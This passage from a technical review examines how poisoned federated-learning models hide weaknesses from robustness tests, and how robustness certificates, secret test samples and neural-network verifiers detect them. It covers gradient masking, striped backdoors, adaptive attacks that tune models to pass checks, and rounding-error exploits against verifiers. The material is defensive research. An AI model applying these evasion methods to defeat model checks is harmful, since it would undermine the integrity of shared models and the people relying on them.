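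Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model scored 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under the full suite. Another fell from 89.48% to zero. Dividing the first model's logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness, as it does for a distilled model.

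Honestly adversarially trained models hold up fairly well under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues dropped from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and their MNIST model from 89.62% to 88.50%. A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is therefore normal, while the 80-point gap in the Krum experiment would be unmistakable. Zizzo and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their distilled models, but it should defeat them because its loss is scale-free.

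Masking can also mislead tests that use gradient-free search. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues made a film-review classifier extremely overconfident by lowering its temperature, without retraining it. Its accuracy under one word-swapping attack rose from 20% to 59%. When the model's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, they provide little information to guide an attack, whether or not it uses gradients. Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test.

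Gradient masking does not prove that someone attacked the server, because it can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports accidental masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. With one ordinary group of settings, it occurred in seven of ten runs that differed only in their random starting values. A server that used PGD to choose between a masked model and a normal one would have kept the masked model, even though it was less robust. The masked model scored 28.72% under PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack, while the normal one scored 24.41% and 20.27%.

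### What a stronger test can still miss

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robust models. But Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that researchers typically measure robustness as accuracy under a fixed PGD attack, and Durgule's own small study does the same. The 2021 attack remains a threat to servers that test with PGD alone.

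A server can test robustness with more than ordinary PGD even when computation is limited. PGD with rescaled logits or a scale-free loss takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD. The full AutoAttack suite takes far more, with about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries for a picture that survives every part, compared with 40 steps for the PGD test that Zizzo and colleagues used on MNIST in 2020. That may be too much for thousands of pictures in every round, but the server can save the full suite for suspicious rounds and the finished model.

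A fixed set of tests is less reliable against attackers who know what it contains. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the usual advice to add adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one group used adaptive attacks to break all 13 of the defences it examined. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, still calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

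Adaptive attacks work best when the tester knows how a defence operates. Researchers who break a published defence can read the paper that describes it. The operator of a server that receives a poisoned model has the weights but no description of what the attackers did, and may not suspect an attack.

AI agents could do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) measured how often language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Claude Opus 4, now an old model, broke 79% of defences written as security exercises but only 30% of those in real research code. Newer models may do better, and attackers can use them too.

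The trigger is harder to rule out than distillation. Rescaling the logits does not reveal it, because its gradients need not vanish and only have to lead somewhere other than the stripes. A gradient-free search can also miss the stripes if the model reacts only to a nearly complete pattern. Nobody appears to have run AutoAttack on the models with stripes, so it is not known whether they would pass. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does. Testing cannot always show this, since some weaknesses escape every efficient test, according to the theorem on undetectable backdoors.

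## Checking updates with robustness certificates

A robustness test tries only some of the allowed changes to a picture, so attackers can build a model that fails on the others. Zizzo and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the server also look for certificates, proofs that no allowed change to a picture alters the model's answer. The server checks for these after every round and discards the round if the results have become much worse.

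### What a certificate proves

For a model $f$, a picture $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, a certificate proves that

$$\arg\max f(x') = T \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is one fixed class. The class need not be the right one, so the server checks that separately.

Masked gradients cannot produce a false certificate, because the proof does not depend on a search. The server calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every image in the box around the picture. If the box contains a striped version of the picture that the network classifies differently, the bounds include that output, even if PGD would never have found the striped version.

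The calculated limits are usually wider than the true range of outputs, so a failed attempt at certification does not prove that a weakness exists. PGD and certificates therefore err in opposite directions:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{genuine robustness} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under PGD}.$$

In the earlier example of ten pictures, PGD gave 60% and the true figure was 20%. A server that certified only the first picture could place the true figure between 10% and 60%.

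### Following a box through a network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which records the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights $W$. If the inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, the outputs are centred on $Wx_0$ and extend $|W|\varepsilon$ to either side, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights.

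Zizzo and colleagues illustrate their own method with a toy layer. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 0.5, and computes

$$x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_4 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The first output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5. Intervals give these ranges correctly but don't capture how the two outputs are related. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 2, although the sum is $3x_1$ and can only lie between 0 and 1.5.

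A zonotope keeps the connection. It writes each number as a central value plus multiples of shared error symbols:

$$\hat{x} = \eta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1.$$

Each symbol must range over the whole interval from −1 to +1, although the 2021 paper states that it equals one or the other. If the symbols took only those two values, the two inputs would have only four possible combinations, the corners of a square, and the proof would not cover the points inside.

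The inputs become $0.25 + 0.25e_1$ and $0.25 + 0.25e_2$. The layer multiplies and adds them term by term:

$$\hat{x}_3 = 0.75 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2, \qquad \hat{x}_4 = 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2.$$

Adding the absolute values of each output's coefficients gives the furthest it can move from its centre, and the two ranges are the same as before. But the sum of the outputs is now $0.75 + 0.75e_1$, because $e_2$ cancels, so its range is exactly 0 to 1.5. On a graph, the possible pairs of outputs form a parallelogram with half the area of the rectangle that intervals would give.

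Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves $x_3$ alone because it is never negative. However, $x_4$ can have either sign, so its graph under the ReLU has a bend, and no expression of this form can follow a bend exactly. Zizzo and colleagues use DeepZono, a method that Singh and colleagues published in 2018, which encloses the bend between two parallel lines. For a number between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the result is

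$$\lambda \hat{x} + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-lu}{2(u-l)}.$$

With $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.125, so the output is

$$\hat{x}_6 = 0.125 + 0.125e_1 - 0.125e_2 + 0.125e_3.$$

The computed range of the ReLU's output is −0.25 to 0.5, although a ReLU never produces a negative number. Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative adds another error symbol and makes the computed range a little wider than the true one. In a deep network this extra width accumulates, and the bounds may become too wide to prove anything.

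### Certified accuracy and certified loss

Suppose the two outputs of the ReLU step are the scores for two classes, and the next layer adds a constant $b$ to the first score. The first class wins for certain if its lead is always positive. Subtracting the zonotopes gives a lead of

$$b + 0.625 + 0.375e_1 + 0.375e_2 - 0.125e_3,$$

which is at least $b - 0.25$. Intervals guarantee only $b - 0.5$, while the true minimum is $b$. If $b$ is 0.3, zonotopes certify the first class and intervals do not. If $b$ is 0.1, neither method does, although the first class wins for every allowed input.

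Certified accuracy is the share of the server's certification pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the server finds a certificate. It drops to zero if the limits are slightly too wide for every picture, so Zizzo and colleagues also use a certified loss:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{q \ne y}\,(z_q - z_y)\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $z_q - z_y$ is the largest lead over $y$ that the calculated limits allow class $q$. In the two-class example with $b = 0.1$, the zonotopes allow the second class to lead by up to 0.15, so the loss is 0.15. With $b = 0.3$, the loss is zero. The loss measures how far a picture is from being certified, so it can rise or fall while certified accuracy stays at zero. Each difference can involve thousands of error symbols, so the server converts it to a plain interval before taking the maximum.

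### The acceptance rule

After each round, the server measures the combined model's ordinary accuracy, PGD accuracy, certified accuracy and mean certified loss. It accepts the model if each of the three accuracies is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it keeps the old model.

Suppose the previous model had 98% ordinary accuracy, 92% accuracy under PGD, 91% certified accuracy and a certified loss of 0.15. The new model needs at least 88.2% ordinary accuracy, 82.8% accuracy under PGD and 81.9% certified accuracy, and a certified loss between 0.135 and 0.165.

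As written, the condition on the loss rejects a model whose loss has improved by more than 10%, which could easily happen early in honest training. It also allows very little change when the loss is close to zero. A practical version would presumably limit only increases and permit some fixed amount of fluctuation. Zizzo and colleagues do not report how often the rule rejects honest rounds. A server operator would need that figure, especially since honest federated adversarial training can be unstable.

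### The 2021 experiment

The experiment had 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and used median aggregation with five clients per round. The attackers acted late in training, in a round where they were a majority of the five clients.

The server set aside some of the training data for its checks. It tried to certify 1,000 MNIST images or 100 CIFAR-10 images, which took similar computing time, and used another 5,000 images to test accuracy. The networks were small, with four layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10.

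Zizzo and colleagues compared an honest model with the two tampered ones, in which attackers had hidden a weakness by distillation or with faint stripes. Each certified entry below gives the accuracy, with the mean loss in brackets.

| MNIST model | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, limit 0.25 | Certified, limit 0.1 | Certified, limit 0.15 | Certified, limit 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% (0.15) | 33.4% (2.72) | 0% (32.96) |
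| Distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% (8,500) | 0% (20,000) | 0% (44,000) |
| Backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% (50.81) | 0% (96.47) | 0% (202.43) |

| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, limit 8/255 | Certified, limit 1/255 | Certified, limit 4/255 | Certified, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60% (0.13) | 0% (596) | 0% (5,400) |
| Distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% (2.1 million) | 0% (95 million) | 0% (370 million) |
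| Backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41% (1.14) | 0% (2,300) | 0% (15,000) |

On MNIST, both tampered models score higher than the honest model under PGD. However, at a limit of 0.1, the server certifies 91.4% of images for the honest model and none for either tampered model.

At 0.25, the limit used in training, the certification method cannot certify anything for any model. Based on these figures, the honest model's actual robustness at that limit could be anywhere between 0% and about 92%. Only the loss still distinguishes the models. The backdoored model's loss is six times the honest model's, and the distilled model's is over 1,300 times the honest model's, so a server that allows the loss to change by 10% would reject both.

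### How much the certificates add

The certificates were less useful on CIFAR-10 than the results suggest, because the backdoored model, at 32.47% under PGD, would probably have failed the 90% rule without them. The certificates clearly expose the distilled models, but PGD with rescaled logits or a scale-free loss would probably do so too, in far less time.

The backdoored MNIST model is the best argument for certificates. It passes the ordinary and PGD checks, and rescaling its logits does not reveal the stripes. The stripes change pixels by at most 0.1, so a striped image lies inside the box that the server examines at that limit. No image that the model misclassifies when the stripes are added can receive a certificate at 0.1.

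The same reasoning does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the stripes change pixels by 6/255 but the server obtained certificates only at 1/255. A picture can have a valid certificate at 1/255 and still be vulnerable to the stripes. Certified accuracy still fell from 60% to 41%, presumably because inserting the backdoor changed the model in other ways. A different backdoor might not have had that side effect.

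At the full limits, the server relies on the loss alone, which proves nothing about any picture. A normal loss means only that the calculated bounds are about as wide as they were in the previous round. The loss also depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Multiplying the final layer of the backdoored MNIST model by about 0.16 would reduce its loss at 0.25 to the honest level. The model would still have no certificates at 0.1, so a server should check at smaller limits as well.

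### Repeated small changes

The rule compares each round only with the one before it, so small declines in robustness can compound. If certified accuracy fell by the permitted 10% twenty times, it would drop from 91.4% to about 11%. If the certified loss rose by 10% twenty times, it would be 6.7 times as large, which is more than the gap between the honest and backdoored MNIST models at 0.25.

Zizzo and colleagues rule this out because clients join at random. But attackers who control nearly one round in four can agree on a plan in advance and carry out the next step whenever three of them are selected together. At that rate, twenty steps would take about 85 rounds.

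Honest rounds in between would undo some of the damage, but the rule as written would reject an honest repair that lowered the loss by more than 10% at once. The attackers would also have to find a series of intermediate models that all pass the checks. Zizzo and colleagues did not test a gradual attack, so it is unclear how hard this would be.

The server could compare each model with the best one it has accepted so far, which would limit the total decline in accuracy to 10%, but it would then reject more honest rounds in which performance dipped by chance. Zizzo and colleagues describe their rule as a baseline that others could refine.

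### Skipped rounds

Attackers who know they will be caught can still waste the rounds they control. In the 2021 setting, they would waste 23.4% of all rounds, and training would take about 30% longer. This delay is a nuisance, but much better than accepting a compromised model. With 60% of the clients, attackers would control 68% of five-client rounds, and training would take about three times as long.

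Under plain averaging, a single malicious client can spoil a round. With 35% of clients malicious, 88.5% of rounds would include at least one, so training could take almost nine times as long. The certificate check therefore still needs a robust aggregation rule for rounds where attackers are a minority.

A server that can recognise its clients could use the skipped rounds to identify attackers. If the attackers spoil every round they control, the server would reject about 43% of the rounds that include a given malicious client, compared with 13% for an honest client. Over 2,500 rounds, each client would take part about 25 times, which may be enough to separate most attackers from honest clients. The attackers could avoid detection by spoiling fewer rounds, but then they would cause less delay.

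DeepZono can take a few seconds to certify a complex picture, and the 2018 paper that introduced it certified only the first 100 test pictures of each dataset. At three seconds each, certifying 100 pictures takes five minutes per round, or almost nine days over 2,500 rounds.

Checking only every tenth round and restoring an earlier model after a failed check would not help much against this many attackers. About 93% of ten-round stretches would include at least one attacker-controlled round, so the server would repeatedly discard honest clients' updates.

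### What the server needs

The check requires clean, labelled data that resembles what the clients hold. The server in the 2021 experiment had 6,000 such images for MNIST and 5,100 for CIFAR-10. Kritharakis and colleagues, whose loss-based defence also needs trusted data, suggest that the server might have collected it before federated training began, or that a trusted client might temporarily act as the server. A hospital network could plausibly arrange either. It is harder for a phone keyboard, because the operator uses federated learning to avoid collecting what people type.

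The server must also be able to see the combined model, which rules out systems that keep the model encrypted from the server. Secure aggregation is still possible, but it would force the server to average the updates, and attackers could then spoil most rounds.

*EIFFeL* (2021) offers a partial solution: it checks individual updates without revealing them and leaves malformed ones out of the sum. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, taking 2.4 seconds per iteration. The framework allows any integrity check in principle, but running a zonotope analysis inside such a protocol would presumably be far too slow.

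### What current tools can certify

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2021. The main comparison is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which each tool has a limited time to either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample.

The strongest tools use branch and bound to deal with the false width that a ReLU introduces. They consider separately the cases where a neuron's input is negative and where it is positive. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the tool doesn't need to enclose the bend. In the toy example with $b = 0.1$, zonotopes alone could not certify the first class, but branch and bound can. If $x_4$ is negative, the second score is zero and the first class leads by at least 0.1. If $x_4$ is positive, the lead is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.1$, which is also at least 0.1.

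Each additional neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes formal verification as NP-complete and slow. Its method rules out parts of the search early and is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on this approach, combined with fast calculation of linear bounds on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems in the main track that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs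 and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems differed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress directly.

Vibecheck came second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Zonotopes are still in use too, and PyRAT, which relies on them, came third in both years.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify it. The number of inputs that may change matters at least as much, as these results from 2026 show:

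| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Problems the best tool settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The 80% for photographs comes from deliberately hard problems, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed pictures that a basic method could certify. The networks in these problems are about the size of the CIFAR-10 model from 2021, which had two to five million parameters by a rough count.

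However, developers had trained them with certification in mind, whereas the 2021 clients used PGD. The closest equivalents in the competition are two image classifiers trained mainly with PGD, but each has only about 70,000 parameters, and the perturbation limit is only 1/255. A 2026 tool therefore probably could not certify much of the honest 2021 model at 8/255.

Training for certification makes a large difference. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 networks that developers had trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification for each picture:

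| Limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the server in the 2021 experiment could certify nothing, while these networks can certify about 35% of inputs. A server with such a model could check real certificates at the full limit instead of relying on the loss. However, these networks have lower ordinary accuracy, at 57% compared with 72.71% for the honest 2021 model.

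Zizzo and colleagues decided against certified training for this reason, and also because it can make a model weaker under PGD and nobody had worked out how to do it in a federated system. Malicious clients could ignore instructions to use certified training, as they can with adversarial training, but the server could examine the result much better.

Time is still a problem, because checking 100 pictures could take a server up to 28 hours under the 1,000-second limit. It would have to stop much sooner. In the competition, SuperSimple, a basic tool that runs PGD and then calculates bounds without branch and bound, settled 46% of all problems. On 60 problems from certifiably trained networks, most of them chosen to be difficult, it found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, while α,β-CROWN settled 38.

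Certificates also depend on the software that produces them. Zizzo and colleagues call the certification algorithm "unassailable", which is true of the mathematics but not of every program. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Rounding errors cause some disagreements, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware but failed on another. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

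### Whether later federated systems use the idea

No later federated system appears to accept or reject rounds based on robustness certificates. Several papers use similar terms for other things. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* uses randomized smoothing to certify federated models, and finds that federated averaging produces more certifiably robust models than clients get by training alone. It studies how robust honest training can be and does not use certificates to block updates.

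In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux and Mármol Campos, 2026), "verifiable" means that anyone can check the server's work. The server publishes cryptographic proofs that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates correctly. The proofs don't reveal any client's update. They protect clients from a dishonest server, but if most of the clients in a round were malicious, the server could presumably still prove that it had combined their updates correctly.

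*iGRAIL* (2026), a system for healthcare data, accepts an update only after checking that it comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered or replayed it. The paper acknowledges that an update can pass these checks and still contain malicious parameters.

*FedFG* (2026) comes closer, because its server tests how each client's classifier behaves before combining the updates. The server has no clean data, so it uses synthetic examples from a generator that the clients trained together, and it excludes clients whose results are far from the median. Both steps depend on honest clients, so a malicious majority could corrupt the generator and determine the median.

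*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies similar mathematics to training instead of to inputs. It keeps an interval for every parameter as training proceeds, and these intervals cover any model that a limited amount of poisoned data could produce. Each basic operation takes at most four times as much computation as usual. The guarantee assumes that the training procedure runs correctly, so it presumably does not cover a malicious client that skips training and writes its update directly.

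## Attackers who know about the certificate check

A certificate rules out every attack on a picture that stays within the box of allowed changes around it, but only within that box. Two handwritten sevens usually differ by much more than 0.25 in some pixels, so neither lies in the other's box, and a certificate for one gives no guarantee for the other.

Certification was slow in 2021, so the server checked only 1,000 MNIST pictures or 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. Zizzo and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that exploits this small sample. The attackers know which pictures the server will certify and what data it uses to measure accuracy. They try to build a model that passes every check on those pictures but is weak on all others. Real attackers would usually know less, so the experiment tests the defence under nearly the worst conditions.

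### Results of the adaptive attack

The attackers could not hide the faint stripes this way, since training the model to pass the certificate check removed the backdoor and left the model robust. This is probably because a certificate at 0.1 guarantees that the stripes cannot change the model's prediction on any certified MNIST picture, and this robustness seems to have extended to other pictures.

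Defensive distillation worked better, but only when the attackers pursued both aims together, because optimising for the certificates alone undid the distillation. The aims conflict because distillation enlarges the logits, and the certified loss grows with them. After PGD adversarial training on the checked pictures, the model classified them correctly, but its certified accuracy and loss stayed poor enough for the server to notice.

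On MNIST, the outcome depended on what the server measured. When it checked only certified accuracy at a limit of 0.1, the attackers produced a model with high ordinary accuracy, a high PGD score and the required number of certificates. The model still had little robustness to changes of 0.25 once they rescaled its logits. The check did protect against changes of about 0.1 or less. The more pictures the attackers had to certify, the more robust the model became to these small changes, even on test pictures the server had never checked.

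At 0.25, where the server has to rely on the certified loss, matching the honest model was much harder. With 500 pictures, half the 1,000 that the server used in the experiment, the attack had found no solution after 72 hours. It succeeded on smaller sets, but the models became more robust as the number of pictures grew.

On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small to satisfy both aims, and that a larger one could.

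### How much a failed attack proves

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that a server can "out compute" an attacker by certifying enough pictures. The MNIST results support this, but they come from one attack on a four-layer network, and that attack's failure to find a way past the check does not prove that none exists.

A large enough network can be the kind of model the attackers wanted. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function there is a ReLU network that matches it as closely as one likes and whose interval bounds are almost exact. If the boxes around checked pictures from different classes do not overlap, a continuous function can give steady, correct answers inside the boxes and be fragile elsewhere. By the theorem, some network computes nearly that function and earns the certificates. However, malicious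 clients cannot enlarge the server's network, and the theorem gives no training method. According to Baader and colleagues, if training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

The optimiser may have been the problem on MNIST. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports that training against more precise bounds, such as zonotopes, often gives worse results than training against plain intervals, because the loss is harder to optimise. Its interval-based methods produced MNIST networks that certified about 94% of pictures at a limit of 0.3. These methods train on tens of thousands of pictures, while the 2021 attack stalled at 500. An attacker who adapted the methods might get further, but the methods would also tend to make the model robust.

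The backdoor route's failure also depends on the server checking at a small limit. An attacker could hide the backdoored MNIST model's high loss at 0.25 by rescaling the final layer, which would leave the backdoor intact.

Other defences have looked strong until someone attacked them differently. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) broke several newer defences, including FLAME and centered clipping, mostly by tailoring an attack to each. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which it calls intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. The 2021 paper used a demanding attack and a second dataset, but all its detailed results against adaptive attackers are from MNIST.

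### Cheaper computing

Faster hardware lets the server certify more pictures. The server also needs less computation than attackers who optimise for certificates, because it calculates the bounds for each picture once per round, while the attackers must recalculate the bounds at every step. An attack that takes 10,000 steps therefore needs at least 10,000 times as many bound calculations as one check of the same pictures.

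The 72 hours in the experiment is far longer than a normal round, but attackers have more time than a single round. The shared model and its scores change little late in training, so attackers could presumably prepare a replacement in advance and wait for a round they control.

Cheaper computing also makes larger networks practical, which may favour attackers. A larger network has more capacity to learn conflicting aims, and it can be much harder to certify. Mao and colleagues trained a larger MNIST network with PGD and could not certify any of the first ten pictures at 0.1, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The small 2021 network had certificates for 91.4% of pictures at 0.1. A server that moved to a larger network could therefore lose the certificates it relies on, unless its clients also switched to certified training.

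### Secret test points

Attackers cannot tailor a model to pictures they do not know. The 2021 paper does not calculate how much secrecy would help, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives an answer. Suppose the server draws $n$ pictures at random after the clients have sent their updates, and certifies a share $\hat p$ of them. Let $p$ be the share of all pictures from the same source that the model would classify correctly with a certificate. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

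$$p \;\ge\; \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 pictures and 99% confidence, the square root is about 0.048, a margin of 4.8 points. If the server certifies 91.4% of the pictures at 0.1, which was the honest model's score in 2021, then at least about 86.6% of all such pictures would receive a certificate. This holds regardless of how the attackers built the model or how much computing power they had. With only 100 pictures, as for CIFAR-10, the margin grows to about 15 points, so a score of 60% at 1/255 guarantees only about 45%.

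At 0.25, the bound is uninformative because the honest model certifies no pictures, and subtracting 4.8 points from zero gives a negative number. Drawing more pictures would not help, because the bound can never exceed the observed share. The server could still measure the certified loss on secret pictures, which would force attackers to match the honest model's loss on pictures in general. However, a normal loss does not prove that a model is robust.

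A model trained for certification would make the bound useful at large limits. At a limit of 0.3, a model that certified 94% of 1,000 secret pictures, about the rate Mao and colleagues reached, would give a guarantee of about 89%.

The guarantee covers only images like those the server samples. *XFED* shows how unrepresentative data can weaken FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares clients' updates with one it computes on its own clean data. As the server's data became more skewed towards one class, the model became less accurate and attacks did more damage.

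Even with representative data, up to 13.4% of pictures may lack a certificate, and attackers can choose where to put the weakness. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors on inputs that look easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in training or test data. A weakness confined to such rare inputs would hardly change the score on a random sample.

### Reusing the test points

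The bound assumes that the model does not depend on the test pictures. This assumption fails when the server reuses the same pictures every round, because its decisions to accept or reject updates reveal something about them. Clients can tell from the next model they receive whether the server accepted the last update.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to account for this. If $k$ bits are enough to describe all earlier results, the chance that the guarantee fails grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. Each decision to accept or reject is one bit, so keeping the same confidence means replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula with $\ln(1/\delta) + k \ln 2$. For 1,000 pictures, 91.4% of them certified, this gives:

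| Earlier decisions on the same pictures | Guaranteed share at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% |
| 10 | 83.8% |
| 100 | 72.2% |
| 1,000 | 32.3% |
| 2,500 | None |

Real attackers would probably learn less than one bit of useful information per round, so the true loss should be smaller. Using new pictures in every round would avoid this loss altogether, but 2,500 rounds would need 2.5 million labelled pictures, and MNIST has only 70,000.

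An easier option is to draw a new random sample each round from a fixed pool. The 2021 server already held 6,000 MNIST pictures and could have certified a different 1,000 each round without doing any extra certification. Attackers who knew the whole pool, but not the next sample, would have to earn certificates on roughly 5,000 pictures to pass reliably, ten times the number at which the 2021 attack stalled. The statistical guarantee would cover only the pool, so keeping the pool secret would still help.

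Auditors of commercial AI systems face a similar problem. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset. The 2021 server's certification set was also public. It consisted of the first 1,000 pictures of MNIST's training set, which is fine for an experiment but a poor choice in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the company must label a large set of examples without knowing which of them the auditor will use. A company hiding unfairness would have to falsify many more answers, which makes the manipulation easier to detect.

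### Checks that use clients' data

No later attack appears to have targeted a certificate check in federated learning. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) cites the 2021 paper and describes a related poisoning attack meant to undo adversarial training. Researchers have done more work on checks of ordinary accuracy, some of which use data that attackers cannot see.

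*BaFFLe* (2020) has a random group of clients test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The paper argues that attackers cannot easily tune a backdoor to pass because they do not know this data. But most of the voters must be honest. Suppose 35% of clients are malicious, five clients train, another random five vote, and a simple majority decides. Attackers would control both groups in about 5.5% of rounds, compared with 23.4% for the training group alone. With 51 voters, they would control both groups in about 0.3% of rounds.

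In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to test each client's update on other clients' private data without revealing the update or the data. They designed an adaptive attack for each defence they compared and ran it with 10 malicious clients out of 100. The table shows ordinary accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Check | Data it relies on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on update size | Public | 45.4% | 12.2% |
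| Distance from a reference update | Public | 96.5% | 29.1% |
| Limit on update size | Other clients' updates | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| SLVR's accuracy test | Clients' private data | 97.4% | 73.3% |

Secrecy may not be the main reason for SLVR's large advantage on CIFAR-10. The size limit that used no public data also failed on that dataset, and SLVR measures accuracy directly while the other methods use only the updates. SLVR needs an honest majority among the clients that supply the test data, so it chooses more than twice as many of them as there are malicious clients. In the 2021 setting, that would mean 351 of the 500 clients.

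### Attacks on the certification software

Attackers might also target the program that issues the certificates. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, describe a user who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. The federated server is in the same position. They exploited rounding errors to make verifiers certify networks that were not robust. Programming mistakes can have the same effect. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in a published certifier that made it certify specially crafted inputs at any limit.

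A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still be wrong about the deployed model. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse a network as if it used exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on particular hardware or software. These networks fooled every verifier tested.

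Malicious clients can change only the weights, and it is unclear whether they could hide such a switch there. A model that runs on phones would be the hardest to protect, because phones use many kinds of processor and the server could not check them all. Fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding errors, is one possible remedy.

A server can at least test its verifier before relying on it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are meant to miss, and a verifier that certifies any of those cases has a bug.
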